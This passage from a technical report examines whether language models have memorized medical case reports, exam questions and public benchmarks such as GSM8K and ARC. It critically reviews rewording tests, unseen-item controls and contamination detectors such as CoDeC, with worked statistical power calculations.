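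Llama's suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 49 of the 70 older cases (70%) and 16 of the 22 newer ones (73%). Its first suggestion was correct for 41% of the older cases and 45% of the newer ones. Buckley and colleagues cite these similar results in response to the concern that nobody outside Meta knows what data the model was trained on.

The samples are too small for this to be very reassuring. The standard error of the difference between 70% and 73% is

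√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 70 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 19 points worse on the newer cases to 24 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 31 points. Accuracy would have to fall from 70% on the older cases to about 39% on the newer ones. If memory added 15 points to the score on older cases, a comparison of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

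Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would take about 350 cases in each group. The researchers found 22 new cases in seven months, and at that rate the series would take about nine years to supply enough new cases. Combining several journals could shorten that time.

*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy* made an earlier and even smaller comparison, and found no significant difference between 54 case reports from before 2021 and 9 from after 2021. By the same calculation, the true difference would have to be about 44 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

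Newer cases may also be easier or harder than older ones. Researchers can check by testing other models whose cutoffs fall after both groups, because a difference in difficulty should affect them too. Cirkel and colleagues did this with 24 German medical licensing examinations from 2019 to 2024, using 7,485 questions obtained from the institute that sets them. Students take the first examination after their second year and the second after their fifth, and each takes place every spring and fall.

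The stated cutoffs of three open-weight models fell between the spring and fall examinations of 2024. The table shows how the models' accuracy on questions without images changed from spring to fall, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and stated cutoff | First examination (points) | Second examination (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, June 2024 | −0.22 (−4.32 to +3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to +4.04) |
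| gpt-oss 120B, June 2024 | −0.14 (−3.57 to +3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to +0.14) |
| Gemma 3, August 2024 | −0.86 (−7.84 to +6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to +4.01) |

All six intervals include zero. On the second examination, three commercial models with cutoffs well after both dates also did worse in the fall, by 2.26 to 3.76 points. So the fall questions were probably harder, which would explain most or all of the drop for gpt-oss 120B and Gemma 3.

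This comparison is much more precise than the one with 22 hospital cases, and it suggests that direct contamination is unlikely to have had a large effect on these models. But the spring examinations took place in March and April 2024, only a few months before the cutoffs. Few copies or discussions of the questions may have reached the web by then, so the models could have remembered older examinations better than these.

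Cirkel and colleagues also checked whether models did better on older examinations, which have had more time to spread online. Across the twelve sittings of each examination, the correlations between date and accuracy were mostly small and had no consistent direction. The strongest was −0.586 (negative values mean better results on older questions), for GPT-5.4 on the first examination. With 13 models and two examinations, one correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. GPT-5.4 also scored at least 98.9% at every sitting of the first examination, so memorization had little room to raise its score.

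The institute restricts access to its questions, so low contamination here is weak evidence of low contamination in case reports that anyone can download. The researchers note that neither check rules out exposure to paraphrased questions on study platforms. Some researchers cannot compare cases from before and after a model's training cutoff, because all their cases are older. For example, the 67 textbook cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* all appeared before the tested models' cutoffs.

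### Asking about the publication itself

Another approach is to ask the model what it knows about the source. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, using an expert consensus rather than a patient case. A panel of 77 surgeons had voted on which details studies of endoscopic spine surgery should report, and the researchers tested whether models would rate 166 of these details similarly.

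To check whether the models had already seen the publication, the researchers put ten questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search turned off. Some questions were about the publication and its authors, others were about the share of the panel that had endorsed a particular item, and two were about items the researchers had invented.

GPT-5.2 gave the correct figure, 92%, for the share of the panel that had endorsed reporting the irrigation pump's settings. This was probably a default guess rather than a memory of the published table, because GPT-5.2 also gave 92% for an invented item. No model could give the authors' names or the publication details.

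The invented items are the best feature of this design, and researchers could easily add them to tests that use patient cases. They could ask a model which journal reported the Bergen mechanic, then ask the same about an invented patient. If the model confidently names a journal for both, its answer about the real patient is weak evidence that it memorized the case.

A failed answer is still hard to interpret. The surgeons completed their consensus in April 2025 and the researchers tested the models in January 2026, so the publication may have been too recent to be in the training data. Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4.1 also showed that whether a model can identify a source is a poor indicator of whether it recalls the answer.

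### Rescoring on items judged clean

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, used a detector to find questions that models had probably trained on, then looked at the scores with those questions removed. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps needed for each question, and a model's reasoning score is the share of these steps that its explanation supports.

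The detector flagged 25.2% of the questions for Google's medical model MedGemma 27B and 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.4% for GPT-4o. On a subset of 200 questions judged clean, final-answer accuracy fell noticeably for a few models, including MedGemma and Llama. Reasoning scores hardly changed for any model.

The drop in accuracy is some of the best evidence that memorization raises scores on medical questions. If the clean questions had been harder, accuracy should have fallen for the other models too. But the evidence depends on the detector, which may have missed some contaminated questions or flagged questions that these two models found easy for other reasons.

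Zhou and colleagues conclude that contamination does not substantially affect their reasoning scores. They did not check whether the experts' explanations had leaked, because the experts had written them for the study. But some of the source datasets, including MedBullets and MedExQA, already come with explanations by other experts, and a model could have learned the same reasoning from those, even if the wording differs. A model that remembers an answer can also often construct a sound explanation for it.

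Reasoning scores also do not measure answer accuracy. MedGemma had the highest expert-judged reasoning score, 0.759, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score and answered 69.2% correctly. A stable reasoning score therefore does not show that a model worked out its answers.

### Reworded and altered cases

The most useful study would reword or alter published cases and compare a model's diagnoses on the new and original versions. No study found for this report does this well enough to separate the effect of memory from other causes of any difference.

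Reese and colleagues come closest to a rewording test. They were concerned that published cases have a polished narrative style that hospital records lack, so they developed a method that parses the clinical text instead of relying on the narrative. Replacing the narrative with extracted findings removes the published wording but, like masking, can also remove useful evidence, such as the order in which symptoms appeared.

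The rewritten cases in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* have a similar problem. Some of the original cases contained the final diagnosis or confirmatory test results, and the rewriting was partly meant to remove these clues. Even a model with no memory of the cases should therefore do worse on the new versions.

*TRAP* tests memory of the same collection by attaching an invented patient number to each case during training, then giving the model only the number and asking for the diagnosis. Like Singh's experiment with invented keys, this test does not show what happens when the identifier is removed.

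Other researchers alter cases to change the correct diagnosis, but they do not start from case reports. For *MamaBench* (2026), experts wrote new cases about maternal and child health, then changed as few details as possible to produce a different diagnosis. The paper uses the term diagnostic fixation for when a model gets the first version right and repeats the same diagnosis for the second. Since the cases were new, this fixation must come from general habits or careless reading rather than memory of a published patient. *MedEinst* (2026) makes similar changes to cases from the existing DDXPlus dataset. In one case, it replaces a history of collapsed lung with one of blood clots and leaves the long description of symptoms unchanged.

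*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compares exam questions with altered versions of them, and accuracy was substantially lower on the altered versions. But the alterations changed the task. Some altered questions required the model to judge several statements, and others had no correct option, so the model had to decline to choose. These formats are harder or less familiar, so a model that had not memorized the originals could also do worse on them.

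Models can change their answers when only the wording changes. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested questions about medical images with rephrasings that kept the clinical meaning. On 500 questions chosen because models changed their answers on them most often, GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19.3% of the rephrasings and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22.8%. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions. Still, a drop in accuracy after rewording may come from sensitivity to phrasing.

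A control group of new cases would separate the two. Researchers could reword published cases from before a model's cutoff and unpublished cases in the same way, then calculate

(published original − published reworded) − (unpublished original − unpublished reworded).

Suppose rewording lowers accuracy from 70% to 60% on the published cases and from 62% to 58% on the unpublished ones. The 4-point drop on the unpublished cases occurs without memory, so the other 6 points of the drop on the published cases are an estimate of how much the original wording aided recall. The estimate misses any recall that still occurs after rewording.

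Altering cases could reveal some of that memory. Researchers could change the Bergen case so that the correct diagnosis is porphyria, then count how often models still answer "lead poisoning". They would make similar changes to unpublished cases and count how often models still give the original diagnosis. If the two sets of cases and changes are equally difficult, a higher rate for the published cases would suggest that models are recalling the printed answer.

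### Recognizing a question without reciting it

The continuation tests give fairly consistent evidence that the commercial models tested rarely recite medical cases or questions when prompted to. Connecting memory to correct answers is harder. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to do this for each of 2,576 medical examination questions. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question. Another model judged whether the reconstructed question tested the same thing as the original.

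The twelve models reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions. On average, they correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Without the answer options, these averages fell to 62.9% and 48.4%, and the gap grew from 7.4 to 14.5 percentage points.

This is probably because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, rather than because memory helped. In the researchers' own checks, two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs judged that the models could have inferred 107 of them from the options and standard medical knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

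That comparison would also hide any memory the models share. If all twelve had trained on web pages about the same well-known case, they might all recall its diagnosis, even if they couldn't reconstruct the question. The case would then look easy, and a continuation test could also miss the memory.

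## Score drops when public benchmarks are reworded

Researchers often reword public benchmarks, though they have rarely reworded published patient cases. They test a trained model on the original benchmark questions and on changed versions, and many treat a lower score on the changed versions as a sign that the model memorized the originals.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the changed ones. Some answers usually go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If L is the share of questions the model loses, G is the share it gains and n is the number of questions, then

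gap = L − G,

and its standard error is

√[(L + G − (L − G)²) ÷ n].

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave Meta's Llama 3 8B several wordings of each of 989 GSM8K problems and took the result that most wordings produced. Their figures imply that the model lost about 8.5% of the problems it had solved in the original wording and gained about 5.2%, both as shares of the whole test. The gap is 3.3 points, with a standard error of

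√[(0.085 + 0.052 − 0.033²) ÷ 989] ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 5.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could have several causes besides memory.

### Rewording the questions

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on about 300 easy and 300 harder questions from ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Each model paraphrased the questions for the other, leaving the answer options unchanged. With paraphrasing, Qwen2.5's score fell from 90% to 84% on the easy questions and from 89% to 83% on the harder ones. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%.

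With 300 questions, even a 6-point drop is imprecise. If rewording changed a model's answers from right to wrong on 10% of the questions and from wrong to right on 4%, the confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 10 points. But all four scores fell, so rewording probably made the questions harder for these models. Navarro Carranza concludes that high scores may partly reflect memorization or a reliance on familiar phrasing. He also found that some paraphrases had added or left out information, and the models could already have seen every question he tested.

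Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more strictly. Two automatic filters removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Human reviewers then checked about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the benchmark. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen3.

On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy over all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy on the original. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a misconception, the change ranged from a 3.9-point drop to a 2.9-point rise, and five models improved. On 152 problems from MATH, it ranged from a 7.3-point drop to a 3.2-point rise.

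Memorization does not seem to explain the consistent drop on GSM8K. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but its accuracy by majority fell by only 0.4. A model that could answer a problem only in its original wording should fail on most of the paraphrases. Judging from these figures, GPT-4.1 solved the original but failed most of the paraphrases on about 1.8% of the problems, and did the reverse on about 1.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from scattered failures on particular paraphrases, which could be careless slips or flaws in the rewording.

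### Altering the numbers and the rules

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of altered problems, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. The result was 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

Scores varied widely between versions, and the best and worst results for Google's Gemma 2 9B were more than 12 points apart. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range, often more than one standard deviation above the center. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly dropped.

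Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the typical altered version, most models would score higher on them, so the 21 results are not independent pieces of evidence.

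In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) altered GSM8K by redefining arithmetic. Their version, GSM8K+, keeps the story and its numbers, but a plus sign might mean "add the two numbers, then subtract 2". The prompt gives the new rules. They trained models to write each calculation as a series of steps that a computer could run, followed by a final answer.

| Trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K+ | Share of problems (%) |
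|---|---|
| Steps give the correct new answer when a computer runs them | 44.3 |
| Model states the correct new answer | 0.2 |
| Model states the original GSM8K answer | 42.0 |

The researchers conclude that the model was repeating memorized answers, but ordinary arithmetic explains the result at least as well. A model that sets up the right steps but adds and multiplies in the usual way will reach the original answer even if it has never seen the problem. It would do so on roughly the problems where its steps were right, which would also explain why the first and last figures are so close.

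Before this training, the same model stated the correct new answer 21.2% of the time after seeing two examples. Any exposure to GSM8K from its developer's training had already happened by then, so that exposure alone can't explain the later failure. The researchers could test for memorization by applying the new rules to freshly written problems. If the model gave the ordinary answer as often as it did on GSM8K, there would be no reason to think it had memorized the benchmark's answers.

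### Writing new problems

Researchers can also replace the whole test with new problems of the same kind. GSM1k, a 2024 set of grade-school problems, was written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to the summary in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both.

Testing a model on new problems removes more of the benefit of memorization than paraphrasing does, because remembering a GSM8K problem doesn't supply the answer to a different one. The new problems need to match GSM8K in difficulty, since harder ones would lower the scores even of models that had never seen GSM8K. If a model scores similarly on both tests, training on GSM8K items may still have raised both scores. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of gain on murder mysteries, where training on some items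 improved performance on others of the same type.

### Disguising the language of a puzzle

In a linguistics olympiad, students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences, then translate new ones. A language model may already know the language or have trained on the published puzzle and its solution. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the languages in 82 puzzles from the UK competition by systematically swapping their letters and letter combinations.

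Random swaps could make a puzzle impossible. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the word's last vowel. The researchers therefore wrote rules for each puzzle that kept related sounds together. Two medalists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the same reasoning still solved every puzzle in it.

The best model score fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 came first. Some of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar spelling. In a randomized trial with 172 people and six fairly easy puzzles, participants scored 5.7% lower on the disguised versions.

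Another test shows that knowledge of the languages also mattered. The researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles and gave GPT-4o only the questions. It scored 0.08 on the originals and 0.02 with the languages disguised. In some cases it translated the sentence, for example from English into Welsh, which it could do without having seen the puzzle. The drop therefore combines the loss of any memorized solutions with the loss of ordinary knowledge of the language.

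Khouja and colleagues also disguised puzzles from the 2025 competition before the puzzles were published. Models still did worse on the disguised versions, although they could not have memorized the originals. The researchers conclude that overlap with the training data is not the only cause of the drop.

### Drops without memorization

Models can also lose accuracy when researchers reword questions that were never public, which the models could not have memorized. Opoku and Banahene wrote 40 science questions in the style of ARC and had a language model write two rewordings of each. When models answered with a letter, two of the five tested, OLMo 2 7B and SmolLM2 1.7B, scored 8.8 points higher on the original questions than on the rewordings.

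The gap also depended on the scoring method. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that SmolLM2 gave to the text of each option, the model scored 8.8 points lower on the first version than on the rewordings. The test had only 40 questions, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Paraphrasing a question can make it harder for every model. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, and the wrong options are designed to fool it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reports that even models that had not been trained on the test items scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased ones. Taken alone, that drop would wrongly suggest that these models had memorized much of the benchmark.

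Larger models are also sensitive to phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on English and Spanish versions of the same multiple-choice benchmarks. Scoring each answer option by its best paraphrase, instead of only its published phrasing, brought the English and Spanish results closer together, so some of the difference came from how the options were phrased.

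Some studies assume that memorization or leakage explains the drop in accuracy after rewording. *SPENCE* (2026) tests models that translate questions into database queries, and finds that accuracy fell considerably as the sentence structure of the paraphrases moved further from the original. The paper tests the hypothesis that rewording has no effect against the hypothesis that accuracy falls because of memorization or leakage. It leaves out the possibility that unusual sentences are harder for the model to interpret, which would produce the same decline on a new benchmark.

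### Memory that leaves no gap

The gap also doesn't measure memorization that still helps on reworded questions, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Opoku and Banahene measured how much carries over by fine-tuning four small models on 100 GSM8K problems in their original wording. They then compared the change in accuracy on those problems with the change on 100 held-out problems. The table gives averages over four training runs.

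| Model | Gain on the original wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases (points) | Resulting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, about three-quarters of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. OLMo's gains are large partly because training lowered its accuracy on the problems left out. But StableLM gained 18 points on the leaked problems and did slightly better on the paraphrases, so a researcher relying on the gap between the two scores would have found no sign of contamination.

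The problem was worse on ARC. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on 100 questions, each followed by the text of the correct option. Compared with questions left out of training, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 points when only the question was reworded. The model could still recognize the memorized answer among the unchanged options. When the researchers reworded the options as well, the gain averaged about 20 points over four runs.

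Navarro Carranza also left ARC's answer options unchanged, so his test could have missed this kind of memory. His 6- to 10-point drops could overstate memorization because the paraphrases were harder, or understate it because the models still recognized the options.

A model trained on paraphrases can even have a negative gap. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on paraphrased test items had an average gap of −9.1 points between the original and paraphrased items, relative to a clean model. Newly written items revealed the contamination, because the models scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new items, again relative to a clean model.

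### Comparing the gap with that on unseen items

The control suggested earlier for patient cases, which subtracts the gap on matched unseen items, also works for benchmarks. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 10 points on 300 public questions and by 7 points on 300 unseen ones. The estimated advantage of having seen the original wording is 10 − 7 = 3 points. If each gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is

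√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10 points. The original 10-point drop was four standard errors from zero, but the comparison can't show whether memory contributed anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point advantage, the researchers would need about 3,300 questions in each set, and the whole GSM8K test set has only 1,319.

The two sets may also respond differently to rewording for reasons other than memory. Opoku and Banahene therefore widen the interval by a margin, ρ, that allows for the largest such difference they consider plausible. With a margin of 2 points, the interval in the example becomes −6 to +12. The data can't determine the right margin, so the researchers report results for several values.

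They applied this control to five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC. The gaps on the public questions ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and no model showed a clear advantage from the published wording. But the unseen sets had only 60 math problems and 40 science questions, so the full procedure would detect a true 10-point advantage in only 5% of tests on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. Like the simple gap, the control also misses memorization that carries over to the paraphrases.

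Matching unseen questions to benchmark questions is also difficult. When OLMo 2 answered with letters, the gap between its original and reworded scores was 1.0 point on ARC and 8.8 points on the invented science questions. The difference of −7.8 points would suggest that having seen a question made its original wording harder. Chance or differences between ARC and the invented questions could explain this result.

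*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* instead gives the same questions to a clean model and subtracts that model's gap from the tested model's gap. This avoids the need to match two sets of questions. After the correction, the average gap was 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the original test items and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmarks' separate training questions. The method assumes that the clean model is as sensitive to wording as the tested model, and researchers rarely have a clean version of a commercial model.

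The paper used the typical gap among 47 public models as the baseline for those models. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs stood out on both paraphrased and newly written items. The clearest was Qwen1.5 110B Chat on GSM8K, with a corrected gap of 16.4 points on paraphrases and 6.1 on new problems. This baseline would hide memorization if most of the models had memorized a benchmark to a similar degree.

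Khouja and colleagues' test with the 2025 olympiad puzzles is close to the control with unseen items, and it uses real competition problems instead of questions invented for the study. Subtracting the score drop on the unpublished puzzles from the drop on the published ones would estimate how much exposure to the published puzzles had helped the models, provided the two groups were equally difficult and the models knew the languages in both equally well.

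## Methods for detecting that a test item was in the training data

A score drop after rewording is only indirect evidence of memorization. Researchers have also built detectors that use a model's training data or behavior to estimate whether it trained on a given text. The detectors a tester can use depend on whether she can see the training data, the probability the model gives to each token, or only the text it writes.

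### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can look for the item directly. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection and wrote this search as a formula. Let b(x, x′) be 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 if they don't. A model has seen item x if

b(x, x′) = 1 for at least one text x′ in its training data.

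Whether a test item is detected in the training data depends on the rule for matching two texts. A word-overlap filter matches them if they share, for example, 13 consecutive words. An embedding search matches them if their embeddings are similar enough. A language model used as a judge matches them if it classifies their content as the same.

The choice of matching method also determines whether the search finds reworded copies. A word-overlap filter would miss a retelling of the Bergen question, but embeddings followed by a language-model judge would probably catch it, as they caught most reworded questions in Yang and colleagues' tests. If the test item itself has been reworded, the tester can search for the original too. For the Bergen question, she should also search for the case report it was based on.

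Few testers have this option. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024, none of the developers had disclosed their training data.

### Scoring a text by its probability

With open-weight models, a tester can usually see the probability of every token. The simplest detector uses the loss, which for a text of T tokens is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T,

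where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text. But a text full of stock phrases also has a low loss, even if it is new to the model.

Several detectors try to correct for this. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%. Gao, Jiang and Yan used a similar familiarity score on financial news. The zlib method compares the model's loss on a text with how much a compression program can shrink that text. Reference methods compare the model's loss with that of a second model that did not train on the text.

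A different test uses the order of the items in a benchmark. If a model never trained on the benchmark file, it should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one. Such a model would rank the published order above all of 99 random shuffles only once in 100 times, by luck. Fu and colleagues caution that this argument may not hold for coding and reasoning benchmarks. The test also can't show whether a model trained on a particular item, and it would miss retellings scattered across the web, which don't preserve the order.

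Fu and colleagues measured how well a model's probabilities show whether a single text was in its training data. They compared up to 1,000 texts that a model had trained on with up to 1,000 held-out texts from the same source, using loss, Min-K% and two other kinds of score. One was based on how many tokens were among the model's top guesses, and the other on how certain its predictions were. The table gives the AUC averaged over all the scores for the sources with the lowest and highest averages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

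| Model | Stage at which it saw the texts | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Pretraining | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Pretraining | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Zephyr 7B | Fine-tuning | 0.56 (one source) |
| BioMistral-NLU 7B | Fine-tuning | 0.52 to 0.74 |

The detectors did no better than guessing on pretraining data. They sometimes worked on fine-tuning data, and a loss-based score reached 0.99 on one medical dataset. Fu and colleagues suspect that models mostly learn general patterns during pretraining instead of memorizing individual texts.

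Schaeffer and colleagues found traces of a single copy of a test set in their models' loss, but they could compare that loss with the loss expected from training without the test set. Outside testers rarely have such a comparison.

Probability scores are even weaker when the training copy is reworded. Fu and colleagues cite two earlier studies, including one by Dekoninck and colleagues, in which many of these scores failed on such copies. This fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that a paraphrase adds much less than an exact copy to a model's memory of the original wording. If the test item is the reworded version, the tester should score the original, because a high loss on the new wording doesn't show whether the model memorized the original.

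### How CoDeC uses added context

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that measures whether a model assigns a text higher probability when another text from the same dataset precedes it.

They compare this to letting a mathematician read past problems during the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who has never seen an olympiad problem would learn useful things, such as that a solution needs every assumption in the problem, but someone who had trained on all the past problems would learn nothing. Similarly, a model that trained on a dataset has already learned its style, vocabulary and layout. The added text can even make its predictions worse by disrupting the word sequences it has memorized.

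CoDeC has four steps:

1. For each text x in the dataset, calculate the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Put another text from the dataset, chosen at random, in front of x and calculate the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Calculate the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that the added text made the predictions worse.

For a dataset of N texts, the score is therefore

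S = (number of texts with Δ(x) < 0) ÷ N.

Zawalski and colleagues skip the first ten tokens of x because the change from one text to another could affect the predictions there. They average Δ(x) over five random choices of added text.

Suppose a tester has 200 case reports from one journal, including the Bergen report. The model gives the Bergen report an average log-probability per token of −2.10 when it appears alone and −2.16 when another of the reports precedes it. The change, Δ, is −0.06, and because it is negative, the report counts toward contamination. If Δ is negative for 170 of the 200 reports, the score is 85%. For reports from a journal that was not in the training data, the average log-probability might rise from −2.60 to −2.45, because the added report gives the model an example of the journal's style. The score uses only the sign of Δ, so different models' scores are on the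 same scale.

Two texts tested with the model Pythia 1.4B show the effect. One was a GSM8K problem about the number of students in a class, which Pythia had not trained on. Putting a problem about ticket prices before it made most of the class problem's tokens more likely, although the two problems share little except their form. The other text was a physics abstract from Pythia's training data. Adding a second physics abstract made nearly all of the first abstract's tokens less likely.

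Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for loss.

Their results on other models show that these thresholds can mislead. Alibaba deliberately trained its Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's training questions, leaving out those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions, as expected. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% on the training questions, which would count as no evidence that it had trained on them. The researchers think larger models rely less on memorization. The thresholds can also produce false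 positives. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on problems from AIME 2025, a math competition held more than a year after the model's pretraining ended.

The method can also fail completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and switch to reasoning or conversation.

CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text as well as memory of particular items. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had not seen. This may help CoDeC detect contamination when the training copies differ from the test. Training on cropped copies, or on copies with random letters or changed capitalization, still raised the score on the original questions. The researchers did not report a test with paraphrases. Those that keep the form of an exam question would probably raise the score too, but lecture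 slides about the Bergen patient might not.

### Using only the text a model writes

Many commercial developers don't reveal token probabilities, so outside testers have to work with the model's written output. The most common approach is a completion test, such as the MELD test that Shao and colleagues used on medical questions. These tests miss most items that were in the training data because models usually need to see a text repeatedly before they can recite it.

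Another method is to delete a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model can often work out the right answer, but it has little basis for predicting which wrong answers the test writer chose. If the Bergen question offered lead poisoning, porphyria, Guillain-Barré syndrome and a blank, a model that filled in the exact missing diagnosis might have memorized the question. It might also have guessed, since the number of plausible wrong diagnoses is limited.

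A tester can also mix the original passage with three paraphrases and ask the model to pick the original. Guessing gives 25%, so one correct choice is weak evidence of memorization. But a model that picks the original for 35% of 400 passages is more than four standard errors above chance. The tester should repeat this with passages the model has not seen, because models may pick human wording over machine paraphrases even without having memorized it.

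Other methods test whether a model's outputs are peaked by sampling many answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. If the answers are nearly identical, the model may be repeating something it has memorized. Fu and colleagues warn of false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where answers vary little anyway.

Completion and choosing among paraphrases both depend on exact wording, so they should fail if the model trained only on a reworded copy. The hidden-option test might still work if the copy kept the original options. Fu and colleagues list checking for peaked outputs among the few approaches that may still work on reworded copies, because the tester compares the model's answers with one another and not with the original text.

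All of these tests can still work when a researcher has reworded the item for an evaluation, if the tester uses the published version. They would then show whether the model has memorized that version, but not whether it recognizes the reworded one.

### Comparing predictions with and without context

A newer method adapts CoDeC's idea to models that return only text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, give a model the beginning of a text and have it predict the next token. They do this twice, once with nothing added and once with excerpts from three similar texts in the dataset placed in front. For each position they calculate

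δ = (1 if right with context, otherwise 0) − (1 if right without context, otherwise 0).

A δ of +1 means the context helped, −1 means it hurt, and 0 means it made no difference. Only about a tenth of positions change. The contamination score is the share of changed positions where the context hurt:

S = hurt ÷ (helped + hurt).

In one example, a small model had trained on a patent text, and context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11. The score is the share of these positions where context hurt, 11 ÷ 13 = 0.85. On a patent from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09. The difference is much less clear for most texts.

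Checking every position would take too many queries, so the researchers check at most 16 positions per text, choosing ones where the preceding words also appear in the added context. At two queries per position, an audit of 100 texts needs at most 3,200 queries.

Lau and colleagues compared their method with other detectors on 11 models whose training data is public. The first two columns of results in the table come from this comparison, and the last comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers randomly chose which datasets to train on. SimMIA and SA-MIA are earlier methods that also work from sampled text.

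| Detector | What the tester sees | AUC, whole datasets | AUC, single texts | AUC, whole datasets with random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | Text | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.858 |
| Verbatim completion | Text | 0.732 | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| SimMIA | Text | 0.674 | 0.558 | 0.607 |
| SA-MIA | Text | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.835 |
| CoDeC | Probabilities | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.951 |
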